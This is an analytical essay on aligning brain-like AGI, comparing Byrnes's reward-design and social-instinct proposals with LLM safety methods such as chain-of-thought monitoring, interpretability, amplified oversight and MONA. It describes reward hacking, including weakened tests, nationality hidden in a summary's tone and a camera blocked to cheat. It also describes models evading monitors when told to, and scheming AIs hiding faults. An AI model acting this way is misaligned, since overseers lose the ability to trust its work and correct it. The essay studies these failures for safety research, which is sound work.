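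Byrnes agrees with most of their forecast but thinks their plan for rewards would fail. An agent rewarded for steps on a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force her to exercise. It could also drug her to improve her sleep figures, or bribe an examiner to improve her Spanish results over five years. Byrnes argues that even a network that can combine a hundred measurements into different reward functions wouldn't help if all of those functions had faults like these.

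Silver had partly anticipated this in a DeepMind podcast. He said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and stop before it covered the world in paperclips, though he didn't claim to have the full answer. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness could force people to produce those signs.

His examples are a little unfair to a young agent, which would first have to learn how to bribe or threaten people. Its early attempts would probably be clumsy and earn bad feedback, so it might learn to dislike threats before it could make them successfully. But it might learn to dislike only failed threats, and Silver and Sutton don't say how their system would learn the right lesson. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes the related point that feedback can correct a bad reward function, but misleading feedback can make it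 worse.

Sutton answered Byrnes briefly on X and set out his broader view in a lecture in Singapore that June. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said we should change the world AI lives in instead of changing the AI, so that cooperation comes naturally to it. He also argued that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control.

Good laws and trade can make selfish people cooperate, but they work best when neither side can take what it wants by force. Byrnes gives the example of Europeans arriving in the Americas, who could have gained from trade with the people already living there but often gained more by killing or enslaving them. An AI that cooperates only when it benefits from doing so might do the same once it became much stronger than people.

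LeCun's design, which he calls "objective-driven AI", relies on fixed, built-in objectives that score predicted results. Designers could include guardrails among these objectives, from simple ones such as not running people over to broad ones such as obeying people and feeling empathy. The system would apply the guardrails each time it plans, so it could reject a bad plan before acting on it, which is an advantage over a reward that arrives only afterwards.

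Byrnes had earlier made the same basic complaint about LeCun's design as he did about Silver and Sutton's proposal. He argues that neither offers a reward function or set of objectives that would produce a safe AI. A robot can detect a collision with a sensor, but nobody knows how to write a test for empathy. Such a test would have to find whatever represents a person's suffering in a world model that the system had learned by itself. The learned critic in LeCun's design could also be wrong even if the built-in objectives were right.

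LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails gradually, as they made jet engines reliable over decades. This plan is sensible as long as engineers can see the failures, but Byrnes mainly worries about an AI that hides its faults, which a jet engine doesn't do.

### Does an AI trained on reward want reward?

In a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*, alignment researcher Alex Turner argued, against a common assumption, that reward doesn't automatically become something an agent wants. Instead, it strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent that earns reward for collecting rubbish may come to want to collect rubbish, without wanting to take control of the computer that issues the reward.

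Turner and Quintin Pope applied a similar idea to people in what they call shard theory. A baby who happens to taste juice gets a reward, which strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before. Soon the sight of juice makes the baby reach for it. Turner and Pope think human values grow out of many such learned tendencies, or "shards", each active in certain situations. Adults end up caring about friends or justice, and many would refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasure. On this account, a crude reward function can produce decent people, so developers may not need one that captures human values exactly.

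A 2023 experiment by Turner and others gives some support to his argument that agents trained with reward don't necessarily come to want it. They studied a network that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the agent by changing them. Training had therefore produced several aims, none of which was simply to get reward. But the agent was small and didn't plan with a world model. A planner like MuZero explicitly predicts reward and chooses moves partly on that basis, so it's closer to wanting reward than Turner's argument suggests.

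Byrnes already accepts part of Turner's point, since his example of the addictive drug depends on people not wanting everything that would reward them. He says his argument about scheming doesn't require an AI to want reward. An AI that sincerely wanted to write a good scientific paper could still use a copy of itself on the internet to pay for experiments. But Turner's objection does weaken his case, because an AI with many modest aims that come and go with the situation would have less use for a fortune than one with a single huge ambition.

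Shard theory may explain how crude rewards produce rich values, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect kind AI, because it doesn't show that every kind of reward would produce good values. A baby who gets rewards from company and affection may grow up to care about people, but an AI that gets reward only from profits would form its shards around profits.

It is hard to tell from an AI's behaviour in training what motivates it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that an AI could do well in reinforcement learning because it wants reward, because it has learned a mixture of habits for different situations, or because it has some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that AI systems are beginning to show signs of something like reward-seeking, but that closely related motives are about as plausible or more so.

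### Byrnes's reasons for hope

Byrnes thinks aligning brain-like AI is possible, and he is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to human evolution, which selected for having many descendants but produced people who use contraception. Byrnes thinks this comparison includes an extra step. Evolution had to shape people's innate drives, which then shaped their desires during their lives, whereas programmers can write an AI's drives directly. He says this is only probably an advantage, because programmers still don't know what drives to write.

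He also thinks an AI can care about more than final outcomes. If it only wants a certain person to end up with power, its best plan might be to lock her up somewhere safe, seize power itself and hand it to her years later. But if it wants her to keep power the whole time, it has to let her overrule it today. An AI with this second goal could still be ambitious and clever, because it would use its intelligence to protect her control rather than get around it.

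A critic in the comments replies that such preferences may not last. Someone who hates touching insects may happily ask another person to pick them up. An AI that doesn't want to kill anyone itself might likewise build a successor that is willing to kill, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to build a successor that wants the same. Byrnes answers that wanting a person to stay in control is a preference about the world, so the AI would want its successors to share it. That seems right, but its designers would still need a reward function that produces this preference. If the reward depended only on what was visible from outside, an AI that merely made the person appear to be in control would earn as much as one that kept the person in control.

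## Could copying parts of the brain make AI safer?

Nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make an AI care about people. The human brain has an evolved reward function that makes most people care about at least some others. If scientists could work out how it does this, programmers might make a brain-like AI less dangerous by giving it something similar.

### Controlled AI and social-instinct AI

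In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his series, Byrnes describes two ways to align a brain-like AI. The makers of a "controlled" AI would decide what it should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without causing a disaster, and give it that aim using the reward function, inspection of its internal workings and other tools. The makers of a "social-instinct" AI would give it inborn drives modelled on those behind human compassion and morality, and let it form its own aims. They would trust it much as we trust a decent colleague without knowing everything that colleague wants.

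Byrnes recommends studying both how to give AI social instincts and how to control it, because nobody knows whether either is possible. He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts, since such drives can lead to kindness in people, while there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. Developers could also combine the two, for instance by giving a controlled AI some compassion in case it does something they never expected.

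A kind upbringing wouldn't be enough for an AI without human social instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and some of those people have been badly mauled. Byrnes thinks a loving family would probably work for an AI that had those instincts, though he doubts it would be necessary.

### How could a circuit produce compassion?

The genome can't simply contain the instruction "feel bad when a friend is upset". On Byrnes's account, the cortex learns all its concepts from scratch, so the genome can't specify in advance which pattern of brain cells will come to mean "Zoe is upset" in a particular person. Byrnes's proposed solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first published in 2024), is that the brain interprets other people's feelings using what it has learned about its own.

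Suppose Zoe turns to face you. Inborn detectors in your brainstem respond to her face and pull your attention towards her and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own bodily feelings. Any feeling your cortex represents at that moment is therefore probably how she seems to feel. Another part of your brain has learned which patterns in the cortex go with your own displeasure, and it responds to the same patterns now. Because the detectors have signalled that you are thinking about a person, the inborn part of your brain treats that response as a sign of Zoe's displeasure rather than yours.

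The reward you get also depends on whether you see her as a friend and on how much the encounter matters to you. Byrnes draws this as a circuit, which we can simplify to

social reward = importance × friendship × how pleased she seems

Friendship is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If importance is 2, friendship is 0.5 and Zoe's distress counts as −6, your reward is −6, which you can remove by cheering her up. If she is an enemy, with a friendship of −0.5, the same distress gives you a reward of +6, so the circuit produces spite as well as compassion.

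Byrnes thinks it also makes people follow norms. When someone looks you in the eye or says hello, you notice how they feel while they are thinking about you, so you learn to want them to be pleased with you in particular. He calls this Approval Reward in *Social drives 2*. If the people you admire value honesty, being honest feels good because they would approve.

Imagining other people's approval brings a little reward too, and Byrnes suspects that people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day. This could be very useful for alignment, because an AI rewarded only for its visible behaviour may learn just to avoid getting caught. Someone who imagines what his friends would think of him has a reason to be honest even when nobody is watching.

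A reader objected that this does more to explain why people follow norms than why they punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar shows your friends that you value honesty only if they already expect honest people to punish liars, so something else must have started the habit. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at those who make their own lives worse. Everyone then learns to read anger as a sign of what a person values, and people can show anger to win approval. The reader found this plausible but pointed out that Byrnes still had to explain how someone comes to count as a friend or an enemy.

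### Which parts of the sketch have evidence?

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the sketch goes on. The latest version, from May 2026, is still a preprint. The best-supported part is that animals have inborn reactions to their own kind, since nearly all of them have ways of mating, fighting or caring for their young that they don't use with other things. The cell groups for aggression and parenting in the rodent hypothalamus also fit the sketch.

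There is some evidence that rats help each other on purpose. In one experiment Byrnes cites, rats in a T-shaped maze chose the arm that helped another rat. In another, rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. As Byrnes admits, neither result requires the circuit he proposes, because a rat might find the sound of a happy rat rewarding. He found no evidence for or against rats going out of their way to hurt rats they hate.

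Psychologists at the University of Southern California have run an experiment with people that tests something close to the friendship part of the circuit. Their college, USC Dornsife, reports that participants came to care more about someone after the experimenters linked that person's joy to a reward for the participants. The effect was small but continued after the rewards stopped. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that people who bring us good things come to count as friends, but it doesn't show which cells are involved.

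Nobody has found the cells that are supposed to tell friend from enemy. Byrnes guesses that they are two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. He also has no direct evidence for the central step, in which a brief loss of attention to your own feelings lets you register someone else's. His theory suggests that people who are hard to excite, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. He hasn't checked this, but it would be fairly easy to test.

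Programmers could use the design even if the brain works differently, but they would lose the best argument for it, that something like it already works in people.

### Would human instincts make an AI kind?

People with normal instincts have kept slaves and fought wars, and Byrnes's own theory helps explain how. In the example above, Zoe's distress gives you a reward of −6. You can remove it by helping her, but you can also look away or tell yourself that she is fine. You can also come to see her as unimportant, which moves the reward closer to zero, or as an enemy, which makes it positive. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes writes that he is more puzzled that people ever pay attention to suffering than that they sometimes ignore it. He thinks they pay attention partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

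Even strong compassion can do harm. It gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually stops them. But that desire also leads people to flatter, lie and hide mistakes, and people already commonly complain that AI systems do the same.

Developers might remove the worst instincts. Byrnes believes different circuits produce compassion for friends and the urge to pick fights, so an AI could have more compassion and less of the urge to fight. He warns that such changes would have side effects, and that some good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. Scientists are also unlikely to understand every circuit, but he hopes they might understand the 20% that produce 80% of our social behaviour.

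An AI would also lack a human body and childhood, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain, so we couldn't predict its behaviour just by looking at people. Byrnes therefore thinks that its makers would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce morals, which nobody has. Extra intelligence wouldn't obviously make the AI more moral. He points out that the mathematician Emmy Noether and William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, were both brilliant, but he considers Noether good and Shockley awful.

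The sketch gives reasons to worry about speed, scale and power. Your sympathy for someone depends partly on how much the encounter matters to you. A very powerful AI might feel little for any one of us, because nobody could do much to help or harm it. People also seek approval mainly from those they admire. Byrnes notes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than people and worked mostly with its own copies might care about other AIs' opinions and ignore ours. It could also edit its own code, so it might switch off an unpleasant feeling that a person would have to live with. Designers could try to fix these problems, for example by setting a minimum for how much each encounter matters to the AI, but they would then be relying on their own engineering rather than on what evolution is known to have achieved.

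Developers might also copy the brain's learning methods and leave out its social instincts, which would be less work. Byrnes thinks highly capable sociopaths show that intelligence doesn't need ordinary compassion. He expects competition to favour more selfish versions later, even if the first company installed generous instincts. This seems to me the most serious practical objection, because it would apply even if the science succeeded completely.

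### What else could AI borrow from the brain?

Other researchers want to copy more than social instincts. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, starts from the observation that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. It proposes imitating how the brain represents and processes information, and using data on brains and bodies to build robust senses and movement. It also proposes training AI systems further on brain recordings, using neuroscience methods to study what happens inside them, and scaling up designs based on theories of human thought.

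Researchers were training AI on brain recordings before the roadmap was published. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of mice and trained an image classifier to represent pictures somewhat as the mice did. This made the classifier more accurate on noisy images. More recently, Omer Moussa and colleagues further trained speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, and the models improved at tasks that depend on meaning. These results are useful, but a system can see and understand well without having good aims.

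Building a working model of part of a brain takes much more data. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a model of mouse visual cortex, trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. It could predict how the cells would respond to kinds of images it hadn't been trained on. Researchers can run experiments on such a model much faster than on a mouse, but nobody has yet used one to make an AI safer.

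Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio directly tested a way to make language models more honest. Inspired by research on empathy, they trained models to have similar activations when reading about themselves and about others. This needed only pairs of prompts and no brain data. In the main test, a burglar asks the model which room to go to, and the model can protect an expensive object by sending him to the wrong room. The training reduced the share of deceptive answers from 74% to 17% in a small model and from 100% to 3% in a much larger one.

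The effects are large, but the training may have taught the models to confuse themselves with the burglar, so that they named the room they would choose if they were stealing. It is also odd to call a model safer because it helps a burglar. A better test would check whether the models still treated themselves and other people differently when they needed to.

None of these experiments tests Byrnes's sketch. An fMRI scanner averages over many thousands of neurons, and the cell groups that interest him are tiny and deep in the brain. He hopes instead for a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, and thinks scientists could map a whole mouse brain within years.

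### Could this research bring dangerous AI sooner?

A map like that might also help people build the AI that Byrnes fears. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) describes the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. The principle is hard to apply when the same research could both improve safety and help people build dangerous AI.

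In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed whole brain emulation, which might be a fairly safe route to advanced AI because a copy of a decent person should keep that person's values. But scientists would learn a lot about the cortex before they managed to emulate a brain, and someone could use that partial knowledge to build AI with some of the brain's methods but without a person's values. Bostrom thought there was reason to believe that this would be worse than AI built without help from the brain, so pursuing emulation, the best of the three outcomes, might lead to the worst.

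Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% with emulation, 40% with AI built in other ways and 60% with partly brain-inspired AI. If research on emulation leads to emulation first with probability q, and otherwise to brain-inspired AI, the risk is

20q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 40q

This is below 40 only if q is above one half, so the research is worth doing only if emulation is more likely than not to come first.

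Supporters of emulation can reply that it requires copying a brain, not understanding it, so they might finish before anyone works out the cortex's algorithm. Byrnes thinks a primate or even human connectome could arrive well before AGI, given enough money. But a connectome isn't an emulation, since it doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. And once scientists had even a rough working simulation, they could experiment on it freely, which would make the algorithm easier to find.

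Another reply, close to Byrnes's position, is that brain-like AI is coming anyway, so safety researchers should at least have the social instincts ready. This is a good reason to study the instincts, but it doesn't justify speeding up research on the cortex, because that would give safety researchers less time to finish their work on the instincts.

LLMs learn some human habits by imitation, so the alternative to brain research may be safer than Bostrom could have expected in 2014. If the alternative's risk in the example were 25% instead of 40%, q would have to be above 87.5%. On the other hand, brain-inspired AI now has to catch up with LLMs before it can do much additional harm.

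If developers could choose which kind of AGI to build first, the case for starting with LLMs would be fairly strong, as long as most of the LLMs' behaviour still came from imitation. Developers could hold back brain-like AI until someone had a good enough reward function for it. But Byrnes thinks LLMs will never become AGI, which would mean developers don't have this choice. Even if he is wrong, one company's restraint wouldn't stop another from building brain-like AI.

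### Can researchers study motives without the cortex?

Byrnes's rule is to work out the brain's motives before the details of how the cortex learns, though he admits he hasn't always followed it. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he recommends a field of "reward function design" and complains that reinforcement learning researchers have cared far more about how to maximise rewards than about what to reward.

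But the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Byrnes's explanation of compassion depends on how the cortex stores feelings, how attention changes what the cortex represents, and when learning switches on and off. A programmer would need to know similar things about an AI to install the circuit in it. Some motives also make a system more capable. Curiosity, for example, helps an agent learn when rewards are rare, and Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI to need it. And if the essay in Asterisk is right about the brain's inborn cost functions, finding them could help developers build a more capable learner.

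Brain maps don't separate the two subjects either. The large map published in 2025 covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. This is part of the region that Byrnes would like people to study last. Scientists could first map the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are also much smaller than the cortex.

That would follow his rule fairly closely. Knowing which cells make a mouse care for its young would do little to help an engineer build a system that can learn physics. Finding out how those cells recognise a learned idea, such as a friend in trouble, would help more, and engineers would need to know this to give an AI useful social instincts.

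## How much alignment research carries over from one kind to the other?

Byrnes sees hardly any overlap between research on making LLMs safe and research on making brain-like AI safe. He sees substantial overlap between brain-like AI and actor-critic model-based RL in general, so he would learn more from a safety result about MuZero than from one about a chatbot. Ryan Greenblatt disagrees, saying in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that many or most of the techniques he thinks about would work on either kind of AGI. His examples are RLHF, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and control (safeguards, such as monitoring and limited permissions, that should hold even if an AI tries to get round them).

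Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as carrying over. Developers can apply RLHF to almost any system whose behaviour people can judge, but it wouldn't necessarily make every such system safe. How useful a method remains for a different kind of AI depends on what it requires of the system.

### RLHF and written principles

Greenblatt is right that RLHF doesn't need an LLM. In 2017, before today's chatbots, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, based on about 900 human judgements of short clips. The robot hadn't learned from any human text. But the same line of work also produced the robot hand that misled the people judging it by only appearing to grasp things.

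RLHF works best on models that are already capable, such as pretrained LLMs. Byrnes adds that RLHF generally makes an LLM a little less capable, so the penalty for drifting too far from the original model helps with both safety and capability. In a brain-like AI, the same penalty would limit capability.

Written principles depend even more on imitation. Byrnes says he understands his colleagues' optimism best when he imagines a much smarter Claude that people could align by putting "act in my long-term best interest" in its instructions. A brain-like AI could understand that sentence well, but it wouldn't automatically have a reason to obey it. Developers could have an LLM reward the AI based on how well its behaviour follows the principles. The principles would keep some of their value as part of this reward function, but the AI might learn to satisfy the LLM without following them.

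### Reading the chain of thought

A second model can read an LLM's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity for safety because it exists only in systems that "think" in human language. They also warn that it may be fragile.

A brain-like AI could use its world model and critic to assess a plan without words. It might talk to itself as people do, but people also make many decisions wordlessly. Monitoring would remain more useful if brain-like AI developed gradually out of LLMs and an LLM still proposed the plans in writing.

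The method is also becoming less reliable for LLMs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, since a model that can't choose what it writes will struggle to hide anything. But in September, Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning outside natural language, using "recurrent depth", in which a model runs its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the reports had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the design.

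In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI said models of this class could evade its monitors when testers told them to, perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Because the testers asked for the evasion, the tests don't show that Astra hides its reasoning in normal use.

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much a model can work out without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some design changes increase the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI considers both imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.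 The UK's AI Security Institute has also followed this trend in its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Research on reading chains of thought may therefore lose much of its value even if nobody builds a brain-like AI.

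### Looking inside the network

Interpretability doesn't need the system to reason in words, but it does need concepts that researchers can find and recognise. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of simpler parts:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most f values to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. If a feature is active mostly in flattering text, researchers may label it "flattery".

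That last step is easier with LLMs, because people can read both the text that activates a feature and the text the model then writes. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) makes this point while adapting the tool to robot-control models, whose output is movement. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) also tries to use interpretability on such models. But these models usually start from networks trained on human text and pictures, so they are an easy test of whether the tools would work on brain-like AI.

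Agents that play Sokoban are a harder test because they learn from reward alone. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained on 250 million moves. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers hadn't given it a world model or a planning procedure.

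Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the agent's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, its plans improved.

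To check that the agent really used these plans, they changed them:

new activations at a square = old activations + w

Here w is the pattern that a probe had learned for, say, "push left" or "never push". The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then tried to make the agent choose the long route, and succeeded between 56% and 99% of the time, depending on the type of level and the layer they changed. With random patterns, they succeeded between 4% and 34% of the time.

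*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar agent in more detail. The team inspected all 96 channels of the agent's working memory and found that 59 stored the future paths of the boxes or the player. Erasing what these channels carried from one step to the next cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The team also made the connections that extend a plan 1.4 times as strong. The agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level.

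These results support Greenblatt, because linear probes, which researchers also use on LLMs, found the plans of an agent that wasn't trained on human text. But Sokoban made the work unusually easy. The network keeps a map of the board, so the researchers knew where to look, and they could guess in advance which concepts a player would need. A plan for running a company can't be laid out on a board in this way. Even in this small network, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

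The Sokoban agents had also stopped learning, while a brain-like AI's concepts would keep changing. There is some reason to think old concepts would survive. In a simplified mathematical model, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) finds that training on a new task doesn't alter features the task doesn't use. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to limit how far an LLM's features drift as it learns new tasks. One version lets each task change only the features it uses, and another preserves the features of a few stored examples from earlier tasks.

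If this worked on a brain-like AI, developers might be able to track an idea like "my user would object" for years. But a fixed list of features has no entry for an idea the AI forms later, and Byrnes worries most about new ideas. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a study of how networks forget concepts, also cautions that the features in such lists only approximately match human concepts.

### Testing and supervising an AI that keeps learning

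Tests before release would tell developers less about a brain-like AI than about an LLM, because its copies would keep learning at work. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per month of its aims going wrong. After three years, the share of copies with bad aims would be

1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30%

even if every copy had passed every test before release.

Repeating the tests would help, but a brain-like AI might remember that the previous three chances to steal money were fake, whereas an LLM normally starts each test with no memory of the last one. Developers of brain-like AI would need to keep inventing new tests or disguise the old ones better.

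Another approach is "amplified oversight", in which weaker but trustworthy AI systems supervise a stronger one. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't work on brain-like AI, and one of his three reasons is that developers would have no suitable supervisor. He thinks LLMs are trustworthy enough but not competent enough to make a huge difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AI trustworthy.

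He also argues that supervising a stronger AI would corrupt the weaker AI doing it. If the stronger AI's aims shift as it discovers new ideas, the supervisor has to learn those ideas to judge its work, and the supervisor's own aims may then shift in the same way.

His last reason is that spot checks save little work when the stronger AI keeps learning. Suppose it has spent six months building a company. Its latest decision depends on everything it has learned about the customers, the staff and its own earlier mistakes. If it has made 1,000 decisions and each depends on all the earlier ones, a supervisor that checks one at random has to work through 500 on average. Checking 0.1% of the decisions would take about half as much work as checking all of them.

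Byrnes's worry about competence has weakened since he published it in 2025, because LLMs can now finish some tasks that take a person a week. An LLM supervisor would also be hard to corrupt in the way he describes, since its weights don't change and developers can restart it for each check. But each restart erases what it has learned about the company, which makes the problem with spot checks worse, so it seems hard to avoid both that problem and corruption.

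Byrnes probably exaggerates how much history a supervisor needs to know, though. An auditor can recognise a forged invoice without knowing why the company entered a particular market, and following an argument usually takes less time than coming up with it. LLM supervisors might therefore catch fraud and break-ins by a brain-like AI, but miss a bad strategy that takes years to cause harm.

The parts of control that don't involve judging the AI's work should carry over better. A limit on how much money an AI can spend works the same way whether the AI learned from text or from reward. The limit could still fail if the AI is better at finding ways around it than the limit's designers are.

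### Rewarding only plans that an overseer understands

MONA, Google DeepMind's method for preventing some kinds of cheating, is unusual because its designers tested it both on LLMs and on an agent with no language model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the observation that ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions according to

reward now + expected later rewards

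This lets an agent learn to do something now, such as weakening a test, because it will make a high reward easier to get later. MONA uses

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer approves steps that look useful for the future, so the agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The approval mustn't depend on how the agent's plan turns out.

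In one experiment, the LLM Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it received less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests that it couldn't influence.

In another experiment, the same kind of LLM summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from its summaries. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the LLM learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and the identical finances of an English teacher with suspicion.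 With MONA, it didn't learn to hide the nationality, and it decided about as well as anyone could without knowing it.

The third experiment used a simple agent that pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. If the honest solution takes 10 steps and the dishonest one takes 30 (the step counts are invented), they score

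honest: 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9

dishonest: 2 − 30 × 0.01 = 1.7

Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. An agent trained with MONA didn't, because blocking the camera brings no immediate reward and the overseer doesn't approve of it.

The hidden signals came back when the researchers based approval in the loan task on the results of having a frozen copy of the model finish the job. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that just prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA could reduce performance somewhat. For example, a system trained this way would have struggled to learn the move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

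The method therefore works on very different learners, at least in small experiments. But it would probably limit a brain-like AI more than an LLM. An LLM trained with MONA keeps whatever ability to think ahead it picked up in pretraining. A brain-like AI would learn to think ahead largely through its critic, which spreads value backwards from later rewards. MONA prevents this spread, so nearly all the AI's guidance about the distant future would have to come from the overseer.

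| Method | What it needs | Would brain-like AI supply it? | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Good behaviour that is already common | No | The procedure, but not the reason it works so well |
| Written principles | A tendency to act on instructions | Not by default | A standard for judging behaviour |
| Reading the chain of thought | Reasoning in words | Probably very little | Little, unless an LLM does the planning |
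| Interpretability | Stable concepts that people can recognise | Partly | Probes and similar tools, though labels may go out of date |
| Tests before release | A system that stays the same | No | The tests, if developers repeat and vary them |
| Supervision by weaker AI | A trustworthy supervisor that can follow the work | Only for simple misconduct | Checks for fraud and break-ins |
| Limits on permissions | Barriers the AI can't get past | This depends on the barriers | Most of it |
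| Reward design | Behaviour that depends heavily on reward | Yes, more than an LLM would | Most of it, though MONA may cost more performance |

### Does reward research already help with LLMs?

MONA is also evidence that research can carry over from reward-based agents to LLMs. The camera problem comes from a toy example Armstrong described in 2015, years before anyone trained an LLM agent with reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues gave LLMs tasks with a similar opportunity, and the LLMs took it. Similarly, anyone who knew about the racing boat that went round in circles would have had a good idea what to expect when developers began rewarding LLMs for passing tests.

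Byrnes's position implies that more of this work will become useful. He says that if LLMs reach AGI, it will probably be because reinforcement learning determines much more of their behaviour and they keep learning while in use. His concerns about reward functions and changing aims would then apply to them too. Work on continual learning is already relevant, since *From Weights to Features* tests its method on LLMs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly uses a fixed sparse autoencoder to track what reinforcement learning changes inside a model.

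LLMs can also help test ideas for brain-like AI. Byrnes hopes to use rewards that depend on what an AI is thinking, and OpenAI roughly tested this idea when it penalised a model's reasoning about cheating. His theory of human social instincts is harder to apply to LLMs because it relies on inborn detectors, shifts of attention and a critic that keeps learning, and a standard LLM has none of these in the form he describes. Even the reward research that does apply has mostly stayed in experiments. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on today's systems and recommend closer monitoring first, though they expect monitoring to become insufficient as AI gets more capable.

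## Should both be studied, and in what proportion?

Some safety methods would still work on brain-like AI, but others would lose most of their value, so a field that studied only LLMs would be badly prepared if brain-like AI arrived. This is a reason to study both, though it doesn't show how many people should work on each.

### Christiano's case for prosaic AI

In 2016, Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, though not the only one. He thought it likely enough to be worth preparing for, and he gave several reasons why work on it would be unusually useful.

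One reason was that researchers could start immediately. They could already write a program that might become a superhuman RL system with enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, but nobody could write a program that would align such a system. Christiano thought that not knowing the details of the future system did limited harm. Suppose every possible design needs a completely different solution, and the most likely design has a 40% chance of being the right one. A researcher who works on that design now has a 40% chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make her work at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as valuable.

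Christiano also expected the lessons to carry over, because any AGI would probably use many of the same techniques as a prosaic one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in 2019, he similarly said that iterated amplification, his method for using AI systems to help people train more capable ones, would probably share subproblems with whatever became important later, even if it failed. This reason was stronger in 2016, when he mainly had reinforcement learning in mind, than it is for today's LLMs, which have less in common with brain-like AI.

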